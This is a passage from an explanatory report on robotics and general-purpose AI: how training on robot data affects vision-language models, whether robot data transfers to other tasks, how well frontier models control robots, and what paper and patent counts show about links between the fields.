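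Co-training seems to protect mainly the abilities that the general data exercises. About 90% of PaLM-E's training mixture was non-robot data, almost all of it images with text. The smallest version still answered questions about images well, scoring 76.2% on VQAv2, but its ability to answer text-only questions collapsed. A developer who wants a robot model to keep its programming skills should probably include code in the mixture rather than rely on captioned images. Differences in the general data may be one reason why co-training works in some studies and fails in others.

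A stricter remedy is to prevent training on movements from changing the VLM. Developers can freeze its weights, or let the action expert use information from the VLM but block corrections from passing back to it. *TwinBrainVLA* keeps a frozen copy of the VLM beside a second copy that learns to control the robot. In the toy model, this remedy holds *w* at 1 and lets only *v* change.

Driess and colleagues tested freezing the language model in PaLM-E. The frozen model kept all its language ability because training did not change it, but it could adapt less to images. The smallest version scored 70.3% on VQAv2 with freezing and 76.2% without. Freezing had mixed effects on robot tasks, which were scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It raised the score for detecting when a robot had failed from 0.77 to 0.91, but slightly lowered the score for judging whether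 an action was possible, from 0.91 to 0.87.

Merging works after training has finished. Developers keep the original weights, θ₀, and the weights after robot training, θ₁, and combine them:

θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and setting α = 1 gives the robot model. Developers can try values in between and keep the one with the best balance. In the toy model, α = 0.5 gives w = 2, the same compromise as equal co-training, without needing the original text data. Real networks are less predictable, because a point halfway between two good sets of weights may perform badly. Merging is most likely to work when robot training has changed the weights only slightly.

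These remedies affect spillover very differently. Co-training lets robot data change the weights that a model uses for other tasks, so it can harm or improve the model's performance on them. Full shielding prevents both. If a company trains an action expert on a million hours of robot work without changing the VLM, the VLM will be exactly as good at mathematics as before. Robotics companies have a strong reason to protect their models' general knowledge, because robots need it, but full shielding, the surest way to protect it, also prevents those models from learning anything general from robots.

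### Near and far transfer in the results so far

Sorted by how closely the tests resemble the training, the results look like this:

| Source | Test | Effect | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Questions about robot images | Large gains | Same kind of task, so not transfer out of robotics |
| Anupam and colleagues | Spatial reasoning (SAT) | No detectable change | Near transfer |
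| Hao and colleagues | Driving, after robot-related data only | No change | Near transfer |
| Qian and colleagues | Nine tests, mostly of street scenes | Four better, five worse | Near transfer |
| Hao and colleagues | Academic questions with images | Gain of nearly 10 points | Far transfer, but with other training added |
| Driess and colleagues | 21 language tests | Large losses in small models, little change in the largest | Far effects, but mostly non-robot data |
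| *TwinBrainVLA* | Visual test | Almost total loss | Harm from training on movements |

The evidence that robot data improves closely related skills, such as judging distances in photographs, is weaker than one might expect, given that robots work among objects at different distances. So far, the clear gains disappear or become erratic when the test differs from the training material. More data or better training methods may well produce gains that hold up on such tests.

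There is hardly any evidence on far transfer. There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same model with and without robot data and compares the two versions on programming, written mathematics or general reasoning in text. MMMU-Pro comes closest in subject matter and the PaLM-E language tests come closest in breadth, but neither study isolates the effect of the robot data. It is therefore too early to rule out that robot data helps with such tasks, though the existing studies give no good reason to expect that it does.

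Small effects in either direction also warrant caution because a few thousand robot questions are tiny compared with the trillions of words and vast number of images a good general model has already learned from. An effect that is invisible at this scale might appear with far more data, which Levine's flywheel of deployed robots could eventually supply. However, the largest models may have already learned most of what they could about the world from robot data, as Qwen's success on the questions about reaching suggests.

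### An experiment that could settle the matter

A fair test would start with several identical copies of a general model and continue training each of them with the same amount of computing power. All would receive the same general data, including text, code and images. For the last 10% of the training, they would receive different things:

- more of the same general data
- questions and answers based on robot recordings
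- the robot movements themselves
- videos of people doing similar chores, with questions and answers

The copy with extra general data shows what ordinary training would have achieved in the same time. If the copy trained on videos of people improves as much as the copies trained on robot data, the benefit comes from videos of physical activity, which researchers can collect without robots.

The effect of robot data on each test is then:

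effect = score with robot data − score with the alternative data

Researchers should choose the tests before they start. For near transfer, they could ask about depth, movement and the stability of objects in ordinary photographs and videos. For far transfer, they could use programming, written mathematics, scientific reasoning and long tasks on a computer. The long computer tasks are worth including because robots have to carry out plans and recover from mistakes, and that is the most plausible general skill for a model to learn from robot data. None of the tests should include pictures of robots.

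Before testing, every copy of the model should get the same brief training in answering questions, so that none fails merely because it defaults to producing movements. Researchers could also test the copies before this training to measure how much lost ability it restores.

The tests need to be large to detect small differences. Suppose two models each get about 70% on a test of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a real gain of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 1.3 points. Comparing the models' answers to the same questions one by one usually reduces the margin further. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, because two runs with identical data can differ by chance.

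PaLM-E's results show why testing one size of model would not be enough. A study of a model with 8 billion parameters might find serious forgetting that disappears at 500 billion. A benefit could also depend on size, if only large models can connect what they learn about stacking boxes with what they have learned about planning. Testing three sizes would at least show whether the effect grows or shrinks as models get larger.

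A university could afford the smallest version of this test, since it only requires further training of an existing model. The largest would probably need a company such as Google DeepMind, which could run the test during training it already planned to do by leaving the robot data out of one copy of the model.

If the copies trained on robot data did better at programming than the one trained on videos of people, that would be the first good evidence of far transfer from robot data. If training on extra general data gave the best results on everything, a company trying to improve its chatbot would have no reason to spend money on robots to collect training data.

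## How much does robotics depend on advances made elsewhere in AI?

Robots now get most of their knowledge of objects and language from AI developed for other purposes, but they still learn to move mainly from robot data. This helps explain why starting from a vision-language model (VLM) makes a robot far more capable than starting from nothing, yet starting from a better VLM often makes no difference.

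### What a robot inherits from a vision-language model

RT-2, a VLA that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, controlled the robot that moved a can to a picture of Taylor Swift. Its developers took VLMs that could already answer questions about images and treated movement as another kind of answer. Each command to the robot was a string of eight whole numbers. One indicated whether to stop, six specified how to shift and turn the gripper, and one set how far to open it. For each part of the movement, the model chose one of 256 steps across the possible range. If the gripper could shift forwards or backwards within a range of 20 centimetres, each step would be about 0.8 millimetres.

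The developers trained the network on robot recordings and web images together. The correct output was a string of numbers for the recordings and a sentence for the images. Because the network learned from both, it could combine its ability to recognize famous faces with its ability to carry cans.

However, RT-2's developers reported that it learned no new motions from the web, only how to apply the skills in its robot recordings to unfamiliar objects and instructions. A caption may describe a man tying his shoelaces, but it doesn't give his finger positions or how hard he pulls.

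Robots can learn precise movements when given more demonstrations. The creator of a set of robot challenges expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, he recalls in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after people had steered them through each task many times. The robots were not yet dependable. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, reports an average success rate of about 52% across the challenges.

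### What general data adds to robot training

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured what different kinds of extra data contribute. The team, based mainly at the Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 VLAs on recordings of a two-armed robot mixed with various other data, then tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 on physical robots.

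Adding questions and answers about images to the training data made the robots better at following instructions, doing tasks they had not trained on and coping with changes such as different lighting. It made no statistically significant difference to tasks they had practised in familiar conditions. This is consistent with general data improving a robot's understanding much more than its movements. Some of the new tasks, such as putting the red food into a container, depended heavily on understanding, and all of them used objects that had appeared in training.

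When trained on all the useful data combined, the model succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at new simulated tasks and completed 69.4% of the work in the physical instruction tests. The paper reports these as improvements of 36.4% and 45.3% over training only on the robot's own recordings. Some of the improvement came from robotics itself. The mixture included recordings of other kinds of robot, and even the image questions came from collections designed for robots, with many questions about where objects are or where to put them.

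Videos of people are another source of data from outside robotics, but training robot models on them doesn't always help much. When Lin and colleagues had a general model describe the videos in words, training on the descriptions helped. When they converted the motion in the videos into a code for the robot model to predict, this helped only if there was little robot data for the task, and the benefit shrank as they added more robot data.

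Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models began to learn from human video only after pretraining on enough varied robot data. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that robot data makes video less useful, but they changed how much data the model had from the robot it would control, while Physical Intelligence changed the variety of the earlier training. A model that has already controlled many robots in many places may more easily treat a human hand as another kind of robot. If so, robotics companies will need a lot of their own data before they can benefit from the huge supply of online video.

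### Do better vision-language models make better robots?

If robots depended closely on general AI, a vision-language model (VLM) that answers questions about images better should also make a better robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine VLMs in *VLM4VLA*. They converted each one into a vision-language-action model (VLA) in the same way, adding less than 1% to its parameters, and trained all of the VLA's parameters on the same robot data. Each robot received a single camera image and no information about its joint positions, so it had to rely on what the VLM extracted from the image.

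The robots were tested in three simulators. In Calvin, a robot attempts five tasks in a row in a setting it has not seen, and the score is the average number it completes. SimplerEnv and Libero measure the share of attempts that succeed. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Starting VLM | Parameters | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
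| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

In the Calvin simulator, vision-language models (VLMs) that were better at answering general questions were also better at controlling robots. There was no clear relationship in the other two simulators. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine VLMs, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. The largest Qwen model did no better than one with a fifteenth of its parameters.

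Chance may explain part of this. Each model made only 96 attempts in SimplerEnv, so the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and most of the ranking could be noise. In Libero, each model made 500 attempts, which reduces the margin to about 6 points, so Kosmos-2's lead of almost 9 points over Qwen3-VL-8B is probably real.

Robots still need VLMs. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of robot model from scratch, its performance collapsed on Calvin and SimplerEnv. But beyond a certain level, a VLM's score on general tests is a poor predictor of how well the robot will work.

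Teaching a VLM about robots before building a robot controller from it didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models further in skills such as pointing at objects, estimating depth and answering questions about robot recordings. Training on one of the datasets, Chen and colleagues' Robo2VLM, improved a model's performance on such questions by 60%, but the controller built from that model did not improve on Calvin. None of the specially trained models beat the original, and the one that came closest had also trained on a lot of general data.

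Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a different VLM in *VLASER*. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on questions about planning, locating objects and spatial relationships raised its average score on 12 tests of these skills from 15.2 to 45.3. They also built robot controllers from the original model and from a version trained only on these questions. With the extra training, the success rate rose only from 41.8% to 43.2% on a simulated single arm, and fell from 55.8% to 54.5% on a two-armed robot.

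The robots improved much more when the questions were about scenes from the robot's own setting. Success rose to 65.1% for the single arm and 67.5% for the pair. The questions covered much the same skills as before, so the gain probably came from seeing the robot's own surroundings from its own viewpoint. This also weakens the case for transfer out of robotics. If spatial skills learned from one collection of images barely help a robot in a different setting, we have less reason to expect them to help with writing code.

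### Why the link is weak, and how training can strengthen it

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the network. Keeping the encoder fixed during robot training lowered one Qwen model's Calvin score from 4.06 to 2.82 and PaliGemma-1's from 3.51 to 0.50. Keeping the Qwen model's word representations fixed instead lowered its score only to 3.87.

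The encoder might have needed retraining only because simulated scenes look different from photographs. To check this, the researchers first trained a VLM to predict movements from real photographs of a robot at work. They then kept its encoder unchanged while training the rest to control the robot. Success in SimplerEnv was 45.7% when the first stage had included training the encoder, 28.0% when it had not, and 27.6% without the first stage. Since the photographs were real, the encoder must have lacked something besides familiarity with simulated scenes. A model can answer "What is on the table?" by detecting a cup, but to pick the cup up it also needs the exact position and direction of the handle.

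Language can connect the two kinds of knowledge if it describes the movement closely enough. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a June study from Xiaomi and several universities, had robot models learn to write a chain of thought, or reasoning in words, before choosing their movements. The researchers started with a model that succeeded in 19.0% of attempts on a difficult simulated benchmark, then added different kinds of text to its training:

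| What the model learned to write | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The goal | −1.2 |
| A plan | −0.8 |
| The reasoning behind the current step | −1.0 |
| The next movement, such as "move left 4 cm" | +4.1 |
| The path of the gripper across the image | +4.8 |
| All of these, with some further details | +8.2 |

Reasoning about the goal or the plan did not help by itself, but adding it to a description of the movement raised the gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points.

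The same study compared nine VLMs of differing strength. Without the reasoning text, a VLM's general ability was only weakly related to how well the robot performed, much as Zhang and colleagues had found, but with the text, robots with stronger VLMs more consistently performed better. The weak relationship therefore comes partly from how engineers train robot models, and better training could make robotics more dependent on general-purpose AI.

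### The argument that frontier models could overtake robotics

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, published in August 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that progress in robotics is only weakly tied to progress in frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Robotics companies mostly use far smaller vision-language models (VLMs) to interpret commands and identify objects. Once a VLM can reliably tell a cup from a bowl, a more capable one adds little, so the release of a new frontier model rarely produces better robots.

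The essay also argues that this could change suddenly. A future model might be fast enough to control a robot directly, or might make the high-level decisions and leave the movements to a VLA. It might also work out robot movements from existing videos, or invent a better way to train robot models. Some of these routes would need little new robot data, so forecasts based on how quickly companies collect it could greatly underestimate how fast robotics will advance. In the full text on Substack, ameliakmichael admits that robots may need data that can only be collected by running them, and notes that coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics.

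The first half of the argument mostly fits the results from VLM4VLA. A VLM may already be good enough at naming objects, but its vision encoder still seems to limit how well the robot moves. The essay also gives too little weight to what frontier models do outside the robot. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, wrote the descriptions of human videos that helped Lin and colleagues' robots. It also described the robot recordings, and those descriptions improved performance on new tasks and instructions more than descriptions from simple rules did. A better general model could therefore improve a robot by labelling its training data, even if the robot still ran on a small VLM.

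Whether frontier models can already control robots depends on how engineers connect the two. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) tested several models on a simulated arm. When the models steered the arm directly, with the simulation paused while they thought, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did much better when a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed each movement and they could accept or change it. On familiar tasks, though, every model did worse than the VLA working alone, because the models sometimes overruled good proposals. On three new tasks that the VLA always failed, the strongest models had some success.

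The researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview a simple tool for direct control, a marker it could move around the camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. This raised its success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The model had evidently had trouble locating objects.

*VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took this idea further in October. Its software draws the directions in which the gripper can move on top of the camera image and gives the VLM the gripper's distance from the nearest surface ahead. The VLM outputs a direction, a distance in centimetres and a rotation in degrees as ordinary text. For example, the direction (0.40, −0.10, 0.91) and a distance of 6 centimetres mean a movement of 2.4 centimetres along the first axis, −0.6 along the second and about 5.5 along the third. Conventional software works out the joint angles,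 the arm moves, and the VLM receives a new image.

Using this method, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and no robot training succeeded in 79.4% of attempts at six simple tasks on a physical arm, including picking up a block and closing a laptop. π0.5 reached 76.1% after training on 30 demonstrations of each task and 96.7% after 50. When the researchers varied the objects' positions, angles and colours, the Qwen model still succeeded 77.3% of the time, but the version of π0.5 trained on 50 demonstrations fell to 40.2%.

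This supports the idea that general models could bypass some of the data collection robotics companies are paying for. The method still depends on robotics, since it requires a calibrated camera, a depth sensor and software to control the joints. Without either the drawn axes or the distance information, the success rate was zero. The VLM folded a towel only a third of the time and generally failed at harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg. After training on robot demonstrations, it hung the cup in 43% of attempts, close to the 50% an established VLA achieved.

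Bigger general models may not solve this by themselves. Yi and colleagues found that success rose steadily from a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to the one with 27 billion, but rose little more at 397 billion. The strongest commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, did somewhat better still, so something other than size may matter.

Speed is a further obstacle. The 27-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 79.4% to 11.7% when it had to answer without reasoning first. A robot arm at a table can pause while the model reasons, but a walking robot would fall over. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot directly takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning. In the near future, a frontier model is therefore much more likely to supervise a fast robot policy than to replace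 it.

### What robots can do now

Yi and colleagues' tasks are easy compared with most of the work people want robots to do. Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in February 2026, counting only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In regular commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Limited real-world use | Delivering food; carrying people around large buildings |
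| Working in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Only parts of the task demonstrated | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

Navigation is the most advanced area of robotics because it tolerates small errors. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but it would miss a glass if its reach were off by that much. Robots handle objects well enough for commercial use where a company can design the surroundings around them. Roboticists put reliability in warehouses above 99%. In homes, success on one task is weak evidence of success on the next. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items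 such as jeans. Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer to new objects, places and tasks, which few demonstrations test. General models may help most with this, since the Qwen model's main advantage over π0.5 was in handling changes to the scene. Robots can already fold unfamiliar clothes in a new home, but nobody has shown one using its earlier training to learn a new recipe from a few examples.

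The robots that depend most on pretrained models are the furthest from regular use. All the leading companies working on household and complex industrial jobs start with a pretrained model, whereas purpose-built systems do well enough at the simpler jobs that robots already do commercially. Some pretrained models were trained mainly on robot recordings or simulations, so using one does not always mean borrowing from another field. But many come from outside robotics, including VLMs and video generators. Figure also uses OpenAI's models to help its robots track their progress through a task.

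### Can a field that borrows so much also lead?

Robotics can borrow many ideas from other fields and still contribute ideas to them. A* and PPO, for example, both built on work from outside robotics. Borrowing may even make contributing easier, because a VLA contains the same kind of network as a chatbot. If a roboticist found a way to teach a VLA new skills without damaging old ones, a language-model developer could try it almost immediately.

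However, a field that mainly adapts other people's models is less likely to be the first to improve them. Roboticists usually work with VLMs of a few billion parameters, while frontier developers moved to much larger models long ago. A fix for a weakness in a small model may be unnecessary in a much larger one. Forgetting may be one such weakness, since the largest version of PaLM-E lost far less of its language ability than the smallest.

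Other areas of AI seem least likely to need the work that robotics does for itself, such as collecting movement data, building action experts and retraining vision encoders to locate details like a handle precisely. VLM4VLA suggests that the image features useful for answering questions differ from those useful for moving an arm. This difference limits how much robots gain from VLMs. It may also limit how much VLMs could gain from robots, though VLM4VLA did not test this.

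Continual learning may be an exception, but language model developers also want to solve it, and they can experiment on larger models without waiting for a robot to finish each attempt.

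## What do papers and patents show about links between robotics and AI?

By counting all the papers or patents in a field, economists and information scientists can avoid the bias of studying only successful methods such as PPO. Their counts show that robotics and AI have become more closely linked since about 2010. The timing is more consistent with AI improving robots than with robotics improving AI. None of the counts measures how much robotics research has helped other AI.

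Researchers use four main methods, and a link found by any of them can have another explanation:

| Method | What researchers look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | AI papers that cite work on robots | Authors also cite work as background or to criticise it |
| Shared classification | Patents that count as both robotics and AI, or industries that hold both kinds | A company can work on both without either helping the other |
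| Series that move together | Robot and AI patents that follow the same path for decades | Cheaper computers or government money could drive both |
| Instruments | An outside influence that gives some companies more robots than others | The same influence may affect AI research in other ways |

Citations come closest to tracing how an idea spread, and instrumental-variable studies to establishing cause, because they approximate an experiment that assigns robots at random. Neither method shows how long AI researchers would have taken to find an idea without robotics.

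### How often fields cite each other

To judge whether one field cites another unusually often, researchers compare the citations with what random choice would produce:

citation ratio = observed share of citations / expected share of citations

If robotics papers make up 10% of a collection but receive 5% of the citations from machine-learning papers, the ratio of citation share to paper share is 0.5. This means machine-learning researchers cite robotics half as often as they would if they picked papers at random.

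*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) calculates ratios of this kind for papers on language, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Researchers in each field cited their own field at 2.1 to 2.7 times the expected rate and the other two less than expected. Vision researchers cited machine learning at close to the expected rate, while language researchers were the most isolated.

That isolation matters because transformers and large-scale pretraining came from research on language. If language researchers seldom cite even computer vision, they probably seldom cite robotics directly. An idea from robotics is more likely to reach them through machine learning, as PPO did.

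Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They found that AI's subfields have increasingly drawn on other disciplines. This is compatible with the first result, since a field can become more open and still cite itself far more than would be expected by chance. On their map of research topics, language research sits somewhat apart from the rest.

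Neither study treats robotics as a separate field. Li and colleagues took their five AI subfields from CSRankings, a ranking of computer science institutions, and robotics is not one of the five. No one seems to have published a count of how often machine-learning papers cite robotics papers, although the method for doing so already exists.

### Is robotics a method of invention?

Economists call an invention a *general-purpose technology* if it spreads to many sectors, leads people in those sectors to innovate, and keeps improving. The electric motor, for example, changed farming, shops and house building as well as factories. A *method of invention* is a new way of producing inventions. The economist Zvi Griliches used the idea to describe a technique that let breeders create many varieties of hybrid corn suited to different places.

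If robotics were a method of invention, it could speed up AI research even if AI developers never used its algorithms. For example, robots might run experiments that lead to better computer chips.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, divide AI into robotics, symbolic systems (which reason with explicit rules) and learning (which includes neural networks). They then sort examples by the two economic concepts:

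| | Not a general-purpose technology | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms for one field, such as those that analyse brain scans | Deep learning |

Robotics falls outside the second row because companies mostly use robots for production rather than research. Automated laboratory equipment makes researchers more productive, but Cockburn and colleagues did not think it had changed how researchers invent things. They allowed for exceptions, such as space probes, and said robotics might change research more in future.

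This judgement is about robots as machines, so it doesn't settle whether robotics research produces useful algorithms. The A* search algorithm, for example, came from robotics research and spread to route planners and video games, which can use it without a robot.

Cockburn and colleagues also counted papers and US patents from 1990 to the middle of the 2010s. A small remainder concerned AI in general.

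| Field | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 58,853 (61%) | 3,832 (28%) |
| Robotics | 20,655 (22%) | 5,524 (41%) |
| Symbolic systems | 11,938 (12%) | 3,930 (29%) |
| All, including general AI | 95,840 | 13,615 |

After 2009, papers on learning multiplied in journals outside computer science, which Cockburn and colleagues take as a sign of a general-purpose technology. In medicine, learning papers rose from 231 in 2004–2006 to 516 in 2013–2015, while robotics papers rose only from 69 to 83. But in neuroscience, robotics papers grew proportionally faster, from 31 to 139, while learning papers rose from 271 to 970. Robotics had the higher percentage growth in six of the 11 subjects outside computer science, though from a much smaller base.

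These figures show where people published, and Cockburn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace how knowledge passed between areas. They also dropped papers that combined robotics, symbolic systems and learning, which are the most likely to contain a spillover. This removed at most about 2,300 of the 98,124 papers found, which hardly affects the totals but makes the data much less useful for studying links.

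Sorting papers by keyword can also hide where a method came from. *Automation-Induced Innovation Shift* (Cong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a version of the keyword list that puts computer vision under robotics and reinforcement learning under neural networks. A paper that tested a reinforcement-learning algorithm on simulated robots would therefore probably count as a learning paper. If it also used a robotics keyword, Cockburn and colleagues would have dropped it.

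### Do robotics and AI form one body of knowledge?

Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli (2023), in *Automation and related technologies*, examined 5.9 million US patent applications published between 2002 and 2019. They conclude that robotics and AI are converging and that economists should treat them as a single body of knowledge. They identified the relevant patents first by official classification codes, then by searching the full text for terms such as "robot" or "neural network".

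| How they identified patents | Robotics | AI | Both | Share of robotics patents that were also AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | 22,931 | 295,688 | 2,179 | 9.5% |
| Codes or keywords | 208,351 | 585,376 | 51,691 | 24.8% |

The overlap between robotics and AI patents depends heavily on how robotics patents are defined. The wider definition includes any patent that uses the word "robot" even once, such as one for a surgical tool that a robot might hold. Under the narrower definition, which uses only patent classification codes, fewer than one in ten robotics patents also concerned AI, and fewer than one in a hundred AI patents also concerned robotics.

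The case for convergence depends mainly on a comparison of the industries that hold the patents. Santarelli and colleagues measured how alike the two sets of industries are with cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²)

Here *xᵢ* is the number of robotics patents held by industry *i*, and *yᵢ* is the number of AI patents. Using each industry's share of the patents instead of the number gives the same result. If there were only two industries, and machinery makers held 60% of robotics patents and 20% of AI patents while computer makers held the rest, the similarity would be about 0.74. It would be 1 if the shares were identical and 0 if no industry held both kinds of patent.

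The actual similarity between robotics and AI patents was 0.90 across all patents. It was 0.66 for core patents, those with the largest share of robotics or AI codes, and 0.93 for patents with the fewest keyword mentions. Machinery makers held about 30% of core robotics patents but 4% of core AI patents. Overall similarity rose over time, but core robotics and AI patents became less similar.

Core patents are a better guide to whether the two fields share knowledge. Patents that mention robots or AI only in passing come from all over the economy, so the industries that hold them would look alike even if the two technologies had nothing in common. The similarity can also be high without any exchange of ideas. If one carmaker patents a welding robot and a voice-controlled dashboard, the similarity rises even if the two teams have never met.

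Of the 23,772 firms with a robotics patent, 10,998 (46%) also had an AI patent. Ideas can pass easily between teams in the same company, as they may have between OpenAI's robot-hand and video-game projects. But these patent counts don't show whether robotics and AI teams at those firms shared ideas.

### Do robot patents follow AI patents?

Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, separate robots that use AI from those that do not. Their data cover 1980 to 2018 and come from more than 90 patent offices. They counted each invention once, even if its owner applied in several countries, and found 257,680 core AI inventions, 50,733 traditional robots and 7,626 "AI-enhanced" robots. They identified the AI-enhanced robots by AI terms in the titles and abstracts of robot patents.

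They then tested for structural breaks, or years in which a series changes abruptly. For both core AI and AI-enhanced robots, the breaks came mostly in 2010 and 2011. Traditional robots had several earlier breaks, including 1991 in mechanical engineering and 1999 in physics and electricity. The timing for AI-enhanced robots was therefore closer to that of core AI than to that of traditional robots, as we would expect if engineers were adding new AI methods to their robots. A smaller study, *Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* (2025), also links the rise in papers on its subject since 2017 to the rapid growth of AI research.

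However, annual counts are too coarse to show which field moved first if the two moved within a year or two of each other. Applicants may also have begun to describe ordinary robots in AI terms once AI became popular, which would make the count of AI-enhanced robots rise along with AI even if the machines had not changed.

Almost any two series that grow steadily will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) reports this kind of growth in both AI and robotics research in each of 15 disciplines. Guidetti and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, for cointegration. Two series that drift over time are cointegrated if the gap between them, after rescaling one of them, keeps returning to the same level.

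The table lists the pairs of series that moved together in this sense, first by where applicants filed their patents and then by where the applicants were based:

| Region | By patent office | By applicant's location |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI and AI-enhanced robots; AI-enhanced and traditional robots | The same two pairs |
| United States | AI-enhanced and traditional robots | None |
| Japan | AI and AI-enhanced robots | None |
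| European Union | AI and traditional robots; AI-enhanced and traditional robots | None |
| South Korea | None | AI and traditional robots |

Guidetti and colleagues attribute the contrast between China and the United States to how the two countries organise research. The Chinese state coordinates companies and universities, while American companies compete with little coordination. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that the test doesn't identify causes. Chinese support for both AI and robots could have made the two series grow together even if neither field benefited from the other.

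Some of the smaller results may be due to chance. The table summarises 30 tests, and at the 5% significance level one or two would be expected to show a link that does not exist. The single links for the United States, Japan and South Korea are all significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. China's results are more convincing because the same pairs appear whether patents are grouped by patent office or by applicant.

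The American result isn't good evidence against spillover either. When Guidetti and colleagues looked at mechanical engineering alone, all three series moved together at the US patent office. One influential algorithm could also change how every laboratory trains its models without noticeably affecting the annual number of patents.

### Companies that use robots patent more AI

Cong and colleagues tried to establish causation. They studied US listed companies, excluding finance and utilities, from 2004 to 2019, and matched them to about 661,000 patents. They measured each company's exposure to robots by dividing the number of robot-related terms in its annual report by the report's length.

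One study measured the direction of research by how closely the resulting patents resembled AI patents. *AI closeness* compares the technical fields that a patent cites with those that AI patents cite, on a scale from 0 to 1. *AI distance* is based on the number of citation links separating a patent from the nearest AI patents.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because a company that had already turned to AI might buy more robots or write about them more often. Cong and colleagues therefore used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden as an instrument. For each US company, they calculated:

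instrument = Σ (share of sales in industry j × European robots per worker in industry j)

If a company earns half its sales from car parts, where the European industry has 20 robots per thousand workers, and half from furniture, where it has two, its value is 11, the average of the two. Cong and colleagues argue that ageing populations encouraged European companies to adopt robots, something an American company's research plans could not have caused. Their estimates use only the part of each company's exposure that the European figures predict.

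When exposure rose by one standard deviation, the next year's patents scored 0.084 higher on closeness to AI and 0.581 lower on distance from AI. The shift was nearly twice as large in companies that already had more AI patents than the typical company. Research and development spending also rose, while the number of patents fell for a few years.

Cong and colleagues suggest that robots produce data that companies can use to develop AI. Their example is Amazon, which bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and gained records of how its robots moved, used energy and broke down. Companies with more exposure to robots also wrote more about data in their annual reports, which supports this explanation only indirectly.

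The study measures robot use, not robotics research. A manufacturer that buys robot arms and then patents software to schedule their work has moved towards AI, but has not necessarily learned anything from a roboticist. The result supports at most an indirect effect, in which better robots sell more widely and their buyers then spend more on AI. Much of that AI could be specific to factories and warehouses.

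There are also reasons to doubt the size of the estimates. The terms that count as exposure to robots include "artificial intelligence", and the terms that identify AI patents include robotics terms such as "sensor network", so the definitions themselves may create part of the link. Using European data helps with the first problem but not the second. The instrument could also fail if another factor, such as foreign competition, pushed the same industries towards robots in Europe and towards AI in the United States.

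Companies' exposure to robots after 2004 did not predict changes in their research between 1988 and 2003, so research trends do not seem to have differed beforehand between companies with more and less exposure.

Closeness rose by 0.145 for language processing, 0.095 for computer vision and 0.069 for planning and control. This pattern is harder to explain, because companies with more robots might be expected to move mainly towards vision or planning and control. Using robots could lead companies to a surprisingly broad range of AI, but a general shift towards computing in certain industries would produce much the same pattern.

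### What patents and papers miss

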